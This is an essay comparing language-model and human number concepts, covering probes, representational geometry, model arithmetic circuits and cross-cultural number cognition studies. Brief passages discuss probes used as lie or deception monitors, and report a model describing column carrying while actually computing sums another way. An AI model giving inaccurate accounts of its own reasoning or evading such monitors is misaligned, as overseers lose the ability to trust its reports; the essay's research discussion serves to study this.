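# Whether AI models' concepts should be expected to match human ones: the evidence from number

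## What it means for a model's concepts to match ours

Large language models are neural networks that learn by predicting text. Their developers choose the training data and the objective, but they don't specify the model's categories, which form during training. People nevertheless instruct and monitor models using human categories. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, includes the aim of preventing "serious harm" to users and others. This aim can guide a model only if something inside the model corresponds to "harm" in roughly the cases where people would use the word. A monitor for "deception" depends on the same kind of correspondence.

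A model can use the same word as we do without having the same concept. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. It also borrows an example about quantity from child psychology. A young child who sees the same amount of liquid in a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one will believe that the tall glass holds more, even after watching someone pour equal amounts. An adult and a child could therefore both want to share juice fairly but disagree about which split is fair. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) had already formalized this point for systems that infer people's values from their actions. Such a system can be systematically wrong about people's values if it ignores the concepts they are using.

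A concept, in this sense, is an internal distinction that a mind or model uses to sort cases and draw inferences. Someone with the concept of an even number can tell 14 from 15, and can infer that 14 marbles will divide equally between two children. An ontology is the set of concepts in which a mind or model describes the world. (Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists.)

Two research projects rest on assumptions about how far a model's ontology overlaps with ours. Ontology identification is the problem of tying a goal stated in human concepts to the right things in an AI's model of the world, which may differ from the human one and may change as the AI learns. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, pointed out that a goal defined over one ontology may have no clear meaning in its replacement. This might happen to an AI whose goal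 is to make diamonds if it revises its theory of physics. Interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's internal computations, what the network represents and how it arrives at its outputs. It works best if people can recognise the concepts they find, and worst if the model relies on alien concepts, which are distinctions for which people have no adequate concept.

### Numbers as points in space

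A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. For each token in its vocabulary it stores a fixed list of numbers, or vector, and this is the token's embedding. While processing a sentence the model computes further vectors, layer by layer, which depend on the surrounding words. These are its activations. The token "3" therefore has a single embedding but one activation in "I have 3 apples" and another in "3 is a prime". (Many papers call both of them embeddings.)

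A vector is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a position in space. The pattern of distances and directions among a model's vectors is called its representational geometry. For example, a toy model could represent each whole number with a vector of two entries, the first giving the number's size and the second being 2 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. Three is then at (3, 2), four at (4, 0) and five at (5, 2). The numbers are in order along the first axis, but three is closer to five (2 units away) than to four (about 2.2).

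Real vectors are much longer. Those in Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model used in many studies of number, have 3,584 entries. The toy picture still partly holds. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) gave four language models short sentences containing the numbers 1 to 9 and compared the resulting activations. In the mathematical version of Qwen2.5, the direction that separates odd from even was almost at a right angle (88.8 degrees) to the direction of increasing size, so moving along one barely changes your position along the other. The direction that separates primes from composites was closer to the direction of increasing size (68.8 degrees), which makes sense because composites become more common as numbers grow.

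Researchers often find such directions with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a chosen property off a model's vectors. A probe learns whatever separates its training examples. Suppose someone trains a probe for "large number" by contrasting 1–9 with 10–99. Every large number in that set has two digits, so a probe for size and a probe for digit count would get identical labels and be the same probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this argument about lie detection. If the training examples all come from situations where the prescribed answer is also the true one, no probe can learn the difference between "true" and "prescribed". In deceptive situations the two labels are opposites, so a probe that scores 0.37 as a detector of truth (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) must score 0.63 as a detector of the prescribed answer. Such a low score does not show that the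 model has stopped representing the truth.

Matching concepts is also harder when the human word covers several things. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a single probe for all deception improved detection by only 0.032 on the same scale, while picking the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. The model may have several concepts for what the writer of a safety policy thinks of as just "deception".

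### Four kinds of match

The claim that a model has "our" concept of seven, or of addition, could mean any of four things: that the model's concept and ours are used in the same way, that they have the same geometry, that they play the same causal role, or that one can be translated into the other.

A person and a model agree in use when they apply a concept to the same cases and give the same answers. For example, both answer 12 when asked for 7 + 5. Ordinary tests measure agreement in use, and people mostly rely on it to judge whether they share a concept with one another. But any set of tests is finite, so two concepts that agree on every tested case may differ on the next one.

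A model's concepts share a geometry with ours when the same things lie close together in both. People are quicker to pick the larger of 1 and 9 than of 1 and 2, and quicker with 1 and 2 than with 8 and 9. Psychologists explain this by proposing a roughly logarithmic mental scale, on which larger numbers sit closer together. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. A scale like the human one accounted for about 61% of the variation in the ratings. Adding a measure of how many characters must change to turn one numeral into the other raised this to about 73%. By that measure, 100 and 200 are close because they differ by only one character. The models' geometry therefore matches ours only in part, because their ratings also reflect how the numbers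 are written.

Two concepts have the same causal role if they affect answers in the same way. If we could delete the carried 1 from the mind of someone adding 36 and 59 in columns, their answer should change from 95 to 85. If a model also adds by carrying, removing some part of it should change its answer in the same way. Researchers test for this with a causal intervention, in which they change an internal vector and observe whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a probe alone cannot establish a concept's causal role. Any system that predicts text well will contain patterns that correlate with things in the world, but it may not use them.

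Number is a clear case where the shape of a model's activations doesn't show which part of them the model uses. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, had Qwen2.5-7B name the larger of two numbers. The model's activations for numbers lie along a curve, but a single straight direction controls the comparison. When activity from a run on 60 and 10 replaces the corresponding activity in a run on 3 and 10, the model names 3 as the larger. The model mostly doesn't need the curve for comparison, though the curve may matter for other tasks, such as addition.

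Translatability means that one concept can be computed from the other, as Fahrenheit can from Celsius by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. The two scales give the same temperature different numbers, but converting between them loses no information. Hu and colleagues found something similar between different uses of number inside one model. The activations for counting, comparing and multiplying mostly point in different directions, but after suitable linear transformations (such as stretching and rotating) they correlate at around 0.8 to 0.9. Translating between a model and a person is harder than translating within a model. Some translations also work in only one direction. You can compute "odd" from "exactly seven", but you can't recover "exactly seven" from "odd" or "roughly seven". And where several translations fit all the evidence, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's famous question arises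 of whether any one of them is correct.

### Right answers by other means

Two systems can use a concept in the same way but represent it differently, as a lookup table shows. A table with a hundred entries can cover every sum of two digits from 0 to 9. It gives 12 for 7 + 5 and never makes a mistake. Its code for seven can be an arbitrary label, no nearer to the code for eight than to the code for two, so the distances between codes don't reflect the sizes of the numbers. The table also has no procedure for counting on. If the entry for 7 + 5 were erased, the table could no longer give that answer, whereas a person who had forgotten it could start from seven and count up five. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a conversational machine that worked like this table, and Beckmann and Queloz use it to illustrate how sceptics see language models.

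Anyone with the key can translate the table's codes into numbers, so translatability is a weak requirement unless there is a limit on how complicated the translation may be. Without a limit, the translator could do all the arithmetic itself, and its success would be no evidence about what it was translating. This is one reason researchers tend to prefer linear maps and simple probes.

Language models can reach the same answers as people by different methods. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the 1. It therefore matches people in both its answer and its account of the method, even though the computation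 that produced the answer differs from that account. Anthropic warns that its tools capture only a fraction of the computation, so the model may use more than these two paths.

A model can add by a different method from ours without the difference showing until the sums are hard. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a small Qwen model adding three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leading digit first, so it needs the carry before it has written any of the digits to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the columns to the right of the hundreds add up to 1.51 hundreds. A pupil working in columns would carry the whole part, 1, but the model's activations vary smoothly with the 1.51. Its errors gather where this quantity is close to a whole number, so that a little noise can change the carry. This evidence comes mainly from geometry, probes and the pattern of errors,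 which is weaker than evidence from an intervention. Researchers have not agreed on a general account either. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work into studies that find a proper algorithm in language models and studies that find a "bag of heuristics".

Requiring identical workings would be too strict, though, because people don't meet that standard among themselves. According to the review *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans*, abacus experts calculate with visual and spatial strategies, often on an imagined abacus, while other people rely on language, yet nobody concludes that the experts mean something else by "plus". How similar two methods seem also depends on the level of detail at which they are described. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that small networks of similar design can learn the same clock-face sums (8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour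 dial) by qualitatively different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that both are versions of one more abstract procedure. A claim about causal role therefore needs to specify a level of description. For someone setting a goal, the relevant level is the one at which a difference in workings would change what the model does in cases that matter.

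### Why number

Human and model concepts resemble each other in areas other than number too. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived representations of words from a model trained on text alone, and the similarities among them tracked human ratings closely (a correlation of about 0.78). But number, unlike similarity, has an exact standard of correctness, so an error can be distinguished from a difference in outlook. If a person and a model disagree about 7 + 5, one of them is wrong, whereas neither is wrong if they disagree about how alike two ordinary objects are.

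Number also comes with a record of how much people differ. Pelland, Greenhill and colleagues (2025) note in *A solid base for scaling up* that almost every society has a system of numerals and that the systems vary strikingly, with close to 200 written notations alone. In *Numeral Systems Across Languages Support Efficient Communication*, Xu, Liu and Regier (2020) analysed 30 languages, whose systems range from a handful of approximate terms to counting systems that can go on indefinitely. The quantities are the same everywhere, but *Current Perspectives on Cognitive Diversity* points out that people picture them differently, depending for instance on the direction of writing. We therefore have to know which parts of our number concepts all people share before asking whether a model's concepts match "ours".

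Psychologists have spent decades timing people as they compare numbers and asking them how similar two numbers seem. Researchers can give language models close equivalents of these tasks. If a model is open, they can also read and alter its activations directly, which nobody can do with comparable precision in a human brain.

Number is probably a favourable case for a match between a model's concepts and ours, because numerals are common in the text that models learn from and most sums have one right answer. Concepts like harm and deception have neither advantage, so a mismatch on number would be a bad sign for them. A good match on number would be weaker evidence about them, because the features that make number easy to test may also make it easy to learn.

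## Approximate quantity in people

People who glance at three cups on a table know at once that there are three. They can also see that thirty cups are more than twenty, but they have to count to know that there are exactly thirty. Psychologists attribute this difference to two abilities that don't require counting. Subitizing is the fast and accurate recognition of up to three or four items. The approximate number system is the ability to judge larger quantities roughly, and many other animals have it too.

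Both abilities appear early in life. Núñez (2017), in *Is There Really an Evolved Capacity for Number?*, disputes the usual interpretation of this research but summarizes its findings. Babies three or four days old can tell two items from three, and six-month-olds can tell 8 from 16 but not 8 from 12. Precision keeps improving into adulthood. According to Feigenson, Libertus and Halberda (2013), in *Links between the intuitive sense of number and formal mathematics ability*, infants can distinguish quantities in a ratio of 2:3 by nine months, and children can distinguish a ratio of 6:7 by six years. Performance peaks at about thirty and then slowly declines.

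Subitizing draws on attention, even though it feels effortless. In *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation*, fourteen people judged how many items they saw, sometimes while doing a second task. Their average answers for sets of two were too high when the second task was demanding and accurate otherwise.

### Weber's law and the error rate

Under Weber's law, the smallest difference people can notice is a constant fraction of the amount they are judging. The law holds for brightness and loudness as well as quantity. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* writes it as ΔI / I = c, where I is the reference amount, ΔI is the just-noticeable difference and c is a constant. Someone who needs two extra dots to notice a change from 10 will need four to notice a change from 20.

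To turn the law into a prediction, researchers treat each perceived quantity as a noisy reading. In the model used in *Are there rapid feedback effects on Approximate Number System acuity?*, looking at n₁ dots produces an internal value drawn from a bell curve. The curve is centred on n₁ and its standard deviation is w × n₁, so larger sets give proportionally noisier readings. The person picks whichever set gives the larger reading. The difference between the two readings also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of w√(n₁² + n₂²), and the person makes a mistake when noise pushes that difference to the wrong side of zero. The chance of this is:

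error rate = ½ erfc( |n₁ − n₂| / (√2 · w · √(n₁² + n₂²)) )

Here erfc is the complementary error function, which gives the area in both tails of the bell curve. Multiplying by ½ leaves only the tail on the wrong side.

Suppose w is 0.15 and the person compares 8 dots with 10. The difference is 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(8² + 10²), or about 1.92. The true difference is just over one standard deviation from zero, so the person is right about 85% of the time. With 18 dots against 20, the difference is still 2, but the noise grows to about 4.04 and accuracy falls to about 69%.

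Psychologists call this fall in accuracy the size effect, meaning that the same difference is harder to see between larger sets. The distance effect is that sets are easier to tell apart when they differ by more, so people comparing 8 with 12 are correct about 97% of the time. The ratio effect combines the two. Comparing 16 with 20 is as hard as comparing 8 with 10 because doubling both sets doubles the noise along with the difference.

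The w in the formula is the Weber fraction. According to the review *Methodological aspects to be considered when measuring the approximate number system (ANS)*, researchers estimate it by finding the value that best fits a person's answers, and a smaller value means finer judgement. In *Education Enhances the Approximate Number System*, Piazza and colleagues (2013) distinguish w, which measures internal noise, from the "behavioural" Weber fraction, the relative difference at which people reach a chosen level of accuracy, typically 75%. The two are close in practice. If w is 0.15, the formula gives 75% correct answers when one set is about 15% larger than the other.

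*Impact of High Mathematics Education on the Number Sense* puts educated adults' precision at an average w of 0.11 to 0.15. Other methods give different values. *Sensitivity to numerosity is not a unique visuospatial psychophysical predictor* reports a group mean of 0.21, and a range of 0.1 to 0.28 across earlier studies of adults. Precision may also depend partly on schooling, as Piazza and colleagues argue, though schooling can't explain why it improves so quickly in the first year of life.

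### A compressed number line

The logarithmic scale that psychologists propose for numerals, often called the mental number line, could also explain these effects with dots. Equal ratios take up equal distances on this scale, so 5 is as far from 10 as 50 is from 100. Weber's law follows if the noise is the same everywhere on the line.

The error formula above, however, assumes evenly spaced numbers whose noise grows with their size, not a compressed line. *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined* gives the equivalent formula for a logarithmic line with constant noise. For w = 0.15, both formulas predict 85% accuracy in comparing 8 with 10 and 69% in comparing 18 with 20. People with either kind of line would give nearly the same answers, although the geometry of their concepts would differ.

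Researchers need evidence other than accuracy to tell a logarithmic number line from an evenly spaced one. *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined* argues that the evenly spaced version fails when a model must also fit response times. If the line is logarithmic, the noise should also be symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2009), in *Response to Comment on "Log or Linear?"*, cite studies of behaviour and of the neural code in monkeys and humans that fit this prediction. But Brannon, Wusthoff and colleagues, in *Numerical Subtraction in the Pigeon*, argue for an evenly spaced scale. Subtraction is a sensible test because the distance between two numbers on a logarithmic line corresponds to their ratio, not their difference. The evidence leans towards the logarithmic line, but it comes from several species and tasks, and people may not use one scale for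 everything.

### How the Mundurukú placed numbers on a line

When Western children first place numbers on a line, they space small numbers further apart than large ones. They switch to even spacing during their first years at school, which could be because their brains mature or because of what they are taught. In *Log or Linear?*, Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2008) tried to separate these explanations by testing 33 adults and children of the Mundurukú, an indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon. Their language has few number words, and they have little or no access to rulers, maps or graphs.

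Each participant saw a line on a computer screen with one dot at the left end and ten dots at the right. They then saw sets of dots, or heard series of tones or number words in Mundurukú or Portuguese, and pointed to where each one belonged on the line. Participants were trained only on the two endpoints and got no feedback after that. A separate block used a line from 10 to 100 dots.

The Mundurukú understood the task. A straight-line relation with the number presented accounted for more than 90% of the variation in average positions, even for tones and words, on which they had no training. But a curve fitted better, because they gave the small numbers more room. The middle of their line from 1 to 10 was at 3 or 4. (On a perfectly logarithmic line it would be at about 3.2, and on an even one at 5.5.)

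American adults evenly spaced number words in both English and Spanish, as well as sets of 1 to 10 dots, which they could easily count. But they compressed the spacing for sets of 10 to 100 dots and for tones. The Mundurukú's placements were more compressed than the Americans' only for small sets of dots and for number words in their first language. So educated adults seem to keep the compressed scale and use it when they can't count.

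Schooling most clearly affected how Mundurukú participants placed Portuguese number words. Those with no schooling placed them erratically, probably because many didn't know what the words meant. Those with one or two years of schooling placed them logarithmically, and those with more spaced them evenly. But the best-schooled participants still placed dots and Mundurukú number words logarithmically, so the same person could put the Portuguese and Mundurukú words for a quantity in different places.

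Dehaene and colleagues conclude that all humans share the intuition that numbers map onto space, that this mapping is logarithmic at first, and that even spacing is a cultural invention. They don't think learning to count is enough to produce even spacing, since young children who can count still compress the line. They guess that it comes from measuring with a fixed unit, and from adding and subtracting until it becomes obvious that every number is one more than the last. The subgroups were small, though. Judging from the statistics, only about eight participants had no schooling and about ten were in the best-schooled group.

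Critics have questioned whether pointing at a line reveals an inner scale. Cantlon and colleagues proposed that the Mundurukú have an evenly spaced scale that gets noisier for larger numbers, and that they placed each number according to how similar it seemed to the two ends. Because similarity depends on ratios, the placements would look logarithmic even though the scale is even. Dehaene and colleagues replied that people would then have a sense of distance between numbers but not use it when asked to show distances. The proposal also doesn't explain why the same people spaced Portuguese number words evenly and Mundurukú ones unevenly. *Money counts* describes a related criticism, that people solve the task by a strategy such as proportional reasoning ("this is about a third of the whole"), which doesn't require an inner scale of either shape. Results from young children don't settle the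 matter. *More linear than log?* found that, of the few studies that asked preschoolers to place sets of dots, some reported even spacing for small sets and others reported compression.

### Order, spacing and direction

A more basic objection is that some of the Mundurukú may not have treated the line as a continuous scale. Núñez, Cooperrider and Wassmann (2012), in *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group*, point out that in 13 of the 35 runs participants mostly pointed to the two ends. Averages can hide this. If half of a group puts 3 at the left end and half puts it at the right, the average is in the middle, where nobody pointed. Dehaene and colleagues had reported extra analyses that they said ruled this explanation out.

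Núñez and his co-authors then ran a similar task with the Yupno, who live in the mountains of Papua New Guinea. The Yupno have number words beyond twenty but no tools for precise measurement. Participants first had to show they understood the words for one to ten by picking the right number of fruits from a pile. Fourteen unschooled adults and six with some secondary schooling passed. The experimenters showed them a 22-centimetre line on a card, described it as a path, and told them that 1 went at one end and 10 at the other.

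Ten of the fourteen unschooled adults repeatedly failed to put 1 and 10 at the correct ends for at least one type of stimulus, including five of the six who had also been shown where 5 belonged. Those who got past this stage with the standard instructions put numbers at one end of the line or the other. On a scale from 1 to 10, their median position was 1.07 for the number 1, 9.82 for 2, and about 10 for every larger number. The schooled Yupno used the whole line, although they somewhat favoured the ends.

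Núñez and colleagues conclude that people can have exact number concepts without a number line. They note that they know of no drawing of a number line from before the seventeenth century, although the Babylonians had developed sophisticated arithmetic long before that. Their result rests on very few people, since the published statistics imply five or six unschooled participants for each type of stimulus. The participants may also have had an intuition of a number line but not shown it because the task was unfamiliar.

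In *Spatial concepts of number, size, and time in an indigenous culture*, Pitt, Ferrigno and colleagues (2021) gave an easier task to the Tsimane', farmer-foragers in the Bolivian Amazon, many of whom have had little schooling. The experimenter placed a block with three dots in the middle of a board with five slots, and the participant added blocks with one, two, four and five dots. Many more of the 96 Tsimane' adults put the blocks in perfect order than the 1.5% expected by chance. But their rows were as likely to run from right to left as from left to right. The same was true of 31 American children aged three to five, while all 18 American adults went from left to right.

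In a second experiment, 60 Tsimane' participants arranged cards showing number (dots), size (circles) and time (bananas from unripe to rotten) along three axes (left–right, up–down and near–far). Individuals didn't have a consistent direction either. Among the orderly arrangements, the same person ran number, size and time in the same direction along a given axis in only 42% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Number and size matched in 80% of cases, but number and time matched in only 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that the brain represents all magnitudes on a single line.

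The Tsimane' and Yupno results are compatible, because a task with five slots tests whether people can put quantities in order, while a task with a blank line also tests how they space them. Together, the studies suggest that people with little schooling readily order quantities in space, but that even spacing and a fixed direction depend on culture.

### Does reading set the direction?

Reading is an obvious explanation for the direction, but the evidence is mixed. Researchers usually test this with the SNARC effect (Spatial-Numerical Association of Response Codes), in which people in Western samples respond faster to small numbers with a left-hand button and to large numbers with a right-hand one, even when they only have to say whether the number is odd or even. *One direction?* (Bulut, Roth and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence that this effect depends on reading. In one well-known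 comparison, Canadians showed the usual effect. Palestinians, who read words and numbers from right to left, showed the reverse. Israelis, who read words from right to left but numbers from left to right, showed neither. But these early studies had only 11 to 20 people per group, and several later ones found the ordinary left-to-right effect in people who read from right to left.

Other habits may matter too. Three- and four-year-olds who couldn't yet read showed a reversed effect after moving a frog across a pond from right to left on a touch screen. To separate such habits from reading, Bulut and colleagues compared Turkish participants with Germans and Iranians, using button presses and a questionnaire about directional habits. Turkish used a right-to-left script until 1928 and has used the Latin alphabet since, so right-to-left habits in drawing or arranging things could have persisted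 after the script changed.

On the questionnaire, which runs from −7 (left to right) to +7 (right to left), Germans averaged −3.65 and Iranians 0.07, close to the midpoint, according to *Culture shapes the SNARC-like effect for visual speed* (Dalmaso, Jansarvatan and colleagues, 2026). The Iranians also showed no clear right-to-left effect for numbers. But when Dalmaso and colleagues asked 30 Iranian students in Italy to judge the speed of moving dots, they found a small right-to-left effect, the opposite of what Italians had shown. The students responded to slow dots about 20 milliseconds faster with the right-hand key, and for fast dots the choice of key made no difference. Dalmaso and colleagues suggest that reading trains people to link direction with speed and time, because the eyes move along the line at some speed, but not to link direction with quantity.

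Some researchers think the left-to-right direction is inborn. *Number-action coupling across the lifespan* (Prabhu, Giraud and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which newborns, some 11 hours old, associated smaller sets with the left, as did young chicks. Pitt and colleagues reply that if the direction were inborn, American three-year-olds should show it too, since everything in their culture reinforces it. They suspect the newborn results have another cause, such as differences between the two halves of the brain. The methods differ so much that both sets of findings could be correct.

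The direction of the number line varies even within one culture. Bulut and colleagues cite estimates that only 35–45% of people in Western samples reliably show the usual left-to-right effect, and 5–10% reliably show the reverse. A left-to-right number line is therefore a poor standard for deciding whether a language model represents numbers as people do. Order and compression are better standards, though compression also varies with what people are judging and how they were taught.

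### Is rough quantity number?

Núñez accepts that people and animals can judge quantities roughly, but denies that this is a capacity for number. A number such as seven is exact, applies to anything that can be counted, can be combined with other numbers, and has a symbol. Someone who has the concept of seven treats it as categorically different from eight, whereas the approximate system distinguishes the two only most of the time. Núñez would keep the word "numerical" for exact, symbolic number and call the evolved abilities "quantical". On this view the name "approximate number system" is a mistake, because it implies that the system's function is to represent exact numbers and that it does so inaccurately.

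Núñez argues that rough quantity judgement is a precondition for arithmetic but doesn't develop into it without language, symbols and practices such as bookkeeping. He compares number with snowboarding, which relies on balance and an evolved ability to steer by sight but also requires boards, warm clothes and lessons. Nobody would call balance "approximate snowboarding" or conclude that humans evolved to snowboard. Evidence from trained animals gives little support to the opposing view that humans evolved a capacity for number, because the training is so artificial. In one task, training monkeys to 75% accuracy at a ratio of 3:4 took more than four months and 20,000 trials.

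People who seem to be roughly comparing numbers could be relying on another property, such as area, since more items usually cover more area. People judge some of these properties more finely than number. In *Sensitivity to numerosity is not a unique visuospatial psychophysical predictor*, the average Weber fraction was 0.05 for size and 0.21 for number.

Several findings support the view that the system represents number. In their 2009 response, which predates Núñez's paper, Dehaene and colleagues noted that the sets of dots in the Mundurukú study also varied in brightness, dot size and average area. The two training trials left participants free to use any of these, but they used number. They also carried the task over from dots to tones, which have no area. Prabhu and colleagues report that newborns can match a number of sounds to a number of objects when the ratio is 3:1, and that they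 still associate small sets with the left when total area and perimeter are controlled. In *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) showed that the Mundurukú can add large quantities approximately, so the system supports a kind of arithmetic.

Núñez has another explanation for the Mundurukú results: every language has words like "few" and "many", and people may be good at reasoning with them. *Dedicated comparatives aid comparisons of magnitude* (Greenacre, Defina and colleagues, 2024) partly tests this. Its participants were bilingual in English and Pitjantjatjara, an Australian language that has single words only for one, two and three. They compared sets of dots equally well in both languages, but compared the lengths of lines less accurately in Pitjantjatjara. This suggests that judging sets of dots doesn't depend heavily on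 the language being used, but it doesn't rule out Núñez's explanation, because both languages have words for "many".

Exactness seems too strict a test for whether something represents number. A bathroom scale that is often wrong by a tenth still measures weight. The snowboarding analogy also fails, because a judgement that one set is larger than another is right or wrong depending on how many items the sets contain, whereas balance isn't about snowboards. Núñez has a stronger case about what the rough system can't do. If w is 0.15, someone comparing 7 items with 8 will pick the wrong set about 27% of the time, and examining the formula's noisy readings more carefully won't give them a concept of "exactly seven". A language model with a compressed scale for size would therefore resemble people in their rough judgements, but could still lack the number concepts people use to share out marbles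 or check a bill.

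## Exact number and number words

The description "exactly seven" becomes false if there is one item more or less, while a rough impression of quantity can still fit. Some languages have no word for seven, so researchers can ask whether people who speak them have the concept anyway.

That question treats two abilities as one. A host might put one plate in front of each guest without counting. The host understands exact equality, in that there are exactly as many plates as guests and taking one away would spoil the match. But the host doesn't know how many guests there are, and couldn't ask a neighbour for the right number of spoons. That would require a way to record the size of the set and communicate it elsewhere, using words, fingers or marks on a stick.

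There are four main accounts of where exact number comes from. The strongest is that number words create the idea of an exact quantity, so people without them have only rough impressions of quantity. Psychologists call this a strong Whorfian claim, after the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who argued that language shapes thought. A weaker account treats number words as a tool for remembering and comparing exact quantities, which people can recognise without the words. Nativists think the concepts are innate, and that children who learn to count are learning names for them. Others think that societies invent exact number when trade or record-keeping makes it useful. The tool account and the cultural one could both be true, because a society might invent number words when it needs such a tool.

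### Matching without counting

The Pirahã are hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Gordon reported that their language had words for roughly "one", roughly "two" and "many", and that their mistakes in matching sets of objects grew with set size. They made mistakes even when they only had to put down one object for each object in view, which suggested that they might lack the idea of exact equality. But the evidence was thin. *Number as a cognitive technology* (Frank, Everett and colleagues, 2008) points out that only four people, all men, provided data for many of the experiments. Gordon also had no translator, and the procedure varied between experiments.

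To check what the words meant, Frank and colleagues showed six adults a spool of thread, added more one at a time up to ten, and asked at each step how many there were. The speakers used *hói* only for one spool, *hoí* for two or more, and *baágiso* for three or more, which looks like "one, two, many". But when four adults did the task in reverse, starting with ten spools, they used *hói* for sets as large as six, *hoí* for four to ten, and *baágiso* for seven to ten. The words therefore seem to be relative, like "few" or "fewer", and the language appears to have no word even for "exactly one". In *The Cultural Origins of Symbolic Number* (2021), O’Shaughnessy, Gibson and Piantadosi ask how many other languages' apparent words for small numbers would also turn out to be relative if tested in both directions.

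Fourteen adults, most of those in one village, did the matching tasks. An experimenter set out some spools, and the participant laid out the same number of balloons in a line. Before most of the tasks, the experimenters demonstrated with two and three spools and corrected any mistakes.

| How the spools appeared | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| In an evenly spaced line, parallel to the balloons | 54 of 56 (96%) |
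| In a line broken into groups of two, three or four | 50 of 56 (89%) |
| In a line pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| In a line that the experimenter then hid | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Dropped one by one into an opaque cup (nine participants) | 12 of 36 (33%) |

In the three harder tasks, the answers had a spread of 15–21% of the number shown, about what the approximate number system would produce. With a spread of 15%, someone who estimates seven spools will put out exactly seven balloons only about 37% of the time. But in the two easier tasks, the participants clearly weren't estimating, and behaved like the host with the plates. Frank and colleagues conclude that the Pirahã understand exact equality but have no way to carry an exact quantity across time or space. They suspect that Gordon's participants failed the simplest task because the objects were batteries, which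 could roll on the uneven surface.

This conclusion is still disputed. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora repeated the one-to-one task in 2012, and the Pirahã they tested failed it, as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues note. Everett and Madora suggested that the earlier group had done better because Madora had tried to teach invented number words in that village. The lessons can't have taught the villagers to count, since they used no exact number words for the spools and failed the harder tasks. But the lessons may have taught them to care about exactness when outsiders asked for a match. This possibility weakens the 96% as evidence that the Pirahã grasp exact equality without any teaching.

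The failures on the harder tasks don't prove that a concept is missing, either. In *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson gave Americans the same kinds of task while keeping their verbal memory busy so that they couldn't count. The Americans performed much like the Pirahã. They had the concept of exactly seven, but without words they couldn't apply it to the spools. The result favours the view that number words are a tool, but it doesn't show that the Pirahã have the concept too, because the Americans had been counting since early childhood.

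### Number words without counting

The Mundurukú have expressions for numbers up to five but don't routinely count with them. In 2004, Pica and colleagues showed them sets of 1 to 15 dots and asked how many there were. Their answers were mostly consistent only for one and two dots. According to O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, people shown five dots used the expression for "five", literally "one hand", only 28% of the time. Other answers included "four", "three", "some" and "many".

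Pica and colleagues tested 55 Mundurukú speakers and a control group of ten French speakers. Discover Magazine's *Counting Without Numbers* reports that the Mundurukú were almost as good as the French at estimating and comparing totals of up to 80 objects, but could not do exact calculations. In the exact task, participants watched up to eight dots go into a container and some come out, then said or pointed to how many remained. The Mundurukú became less accurate as the starting set grew. The answer was always zero, one or two, which everyone could express, so the difficulty was in keeping track of the exact size of the starting set.

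Words are not the only possible tool for counting. When prompted, some of the Mundurukú could count dots slowly and silently by matching their fingers and toes to them. The psychologist Edward Gibson, one of Frank's co-authors, says in MIT News' *Study suggests words are needed to think about numbers* that people need some independent way to represent a number such as six, but that they could use their fingers.

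Research with American children also suggests that knowing how to count matters more than knowing number words. In *Counting and the Ontogenetic Origins of Exact Equality*, Schneider, Brockbank and colleagues (2022) gave set-matching tasks to children aged three to five. The children who matched sets exactly tended to understand how counting produces a set of a given size, though some who understood this still failed. Knowing what a few number words meant was not enough. A language could therefore have a word for "five" even if its speakers had little use for exactly five.

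### Separating words from the rest of culture

A comparison between the Pirahã and Americans can't isolate the effect of number words, because the two groups differ in many other ways. The Pirahã don't keep track of ages or use money or units of measurement, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the “Cognitive Technology” of Number Words*. The Psychologist reports that some researchers think such groups are indifferent to large exact numbers, not incapable of forming concepts of them.

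*Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* (Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi, 2022) avoided part of this problem by comparing people within one society. The Tsimane' language has a full set of numerals, but some adults know many more of them than others. Fifteen participants could count only to somewhere between 6 and 20, and fifteen could count to at least 40. Each saw a row of pebbles and tried to lay out the same number, either in a parallel row or in a row at right angles to the first. The experimenters added a pebble after each correct answer and removed one after each mistake.

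High-counters made no mistakes with parallel rows. With rows at right angles, they became less accurate after about 28 pebbles, and low-counters lost track between 7 and 11. People switched from exact matching to estimating at or below the highest number they could count to. For example, someone who could count to 15 would start making mistakes around 13 or 14.

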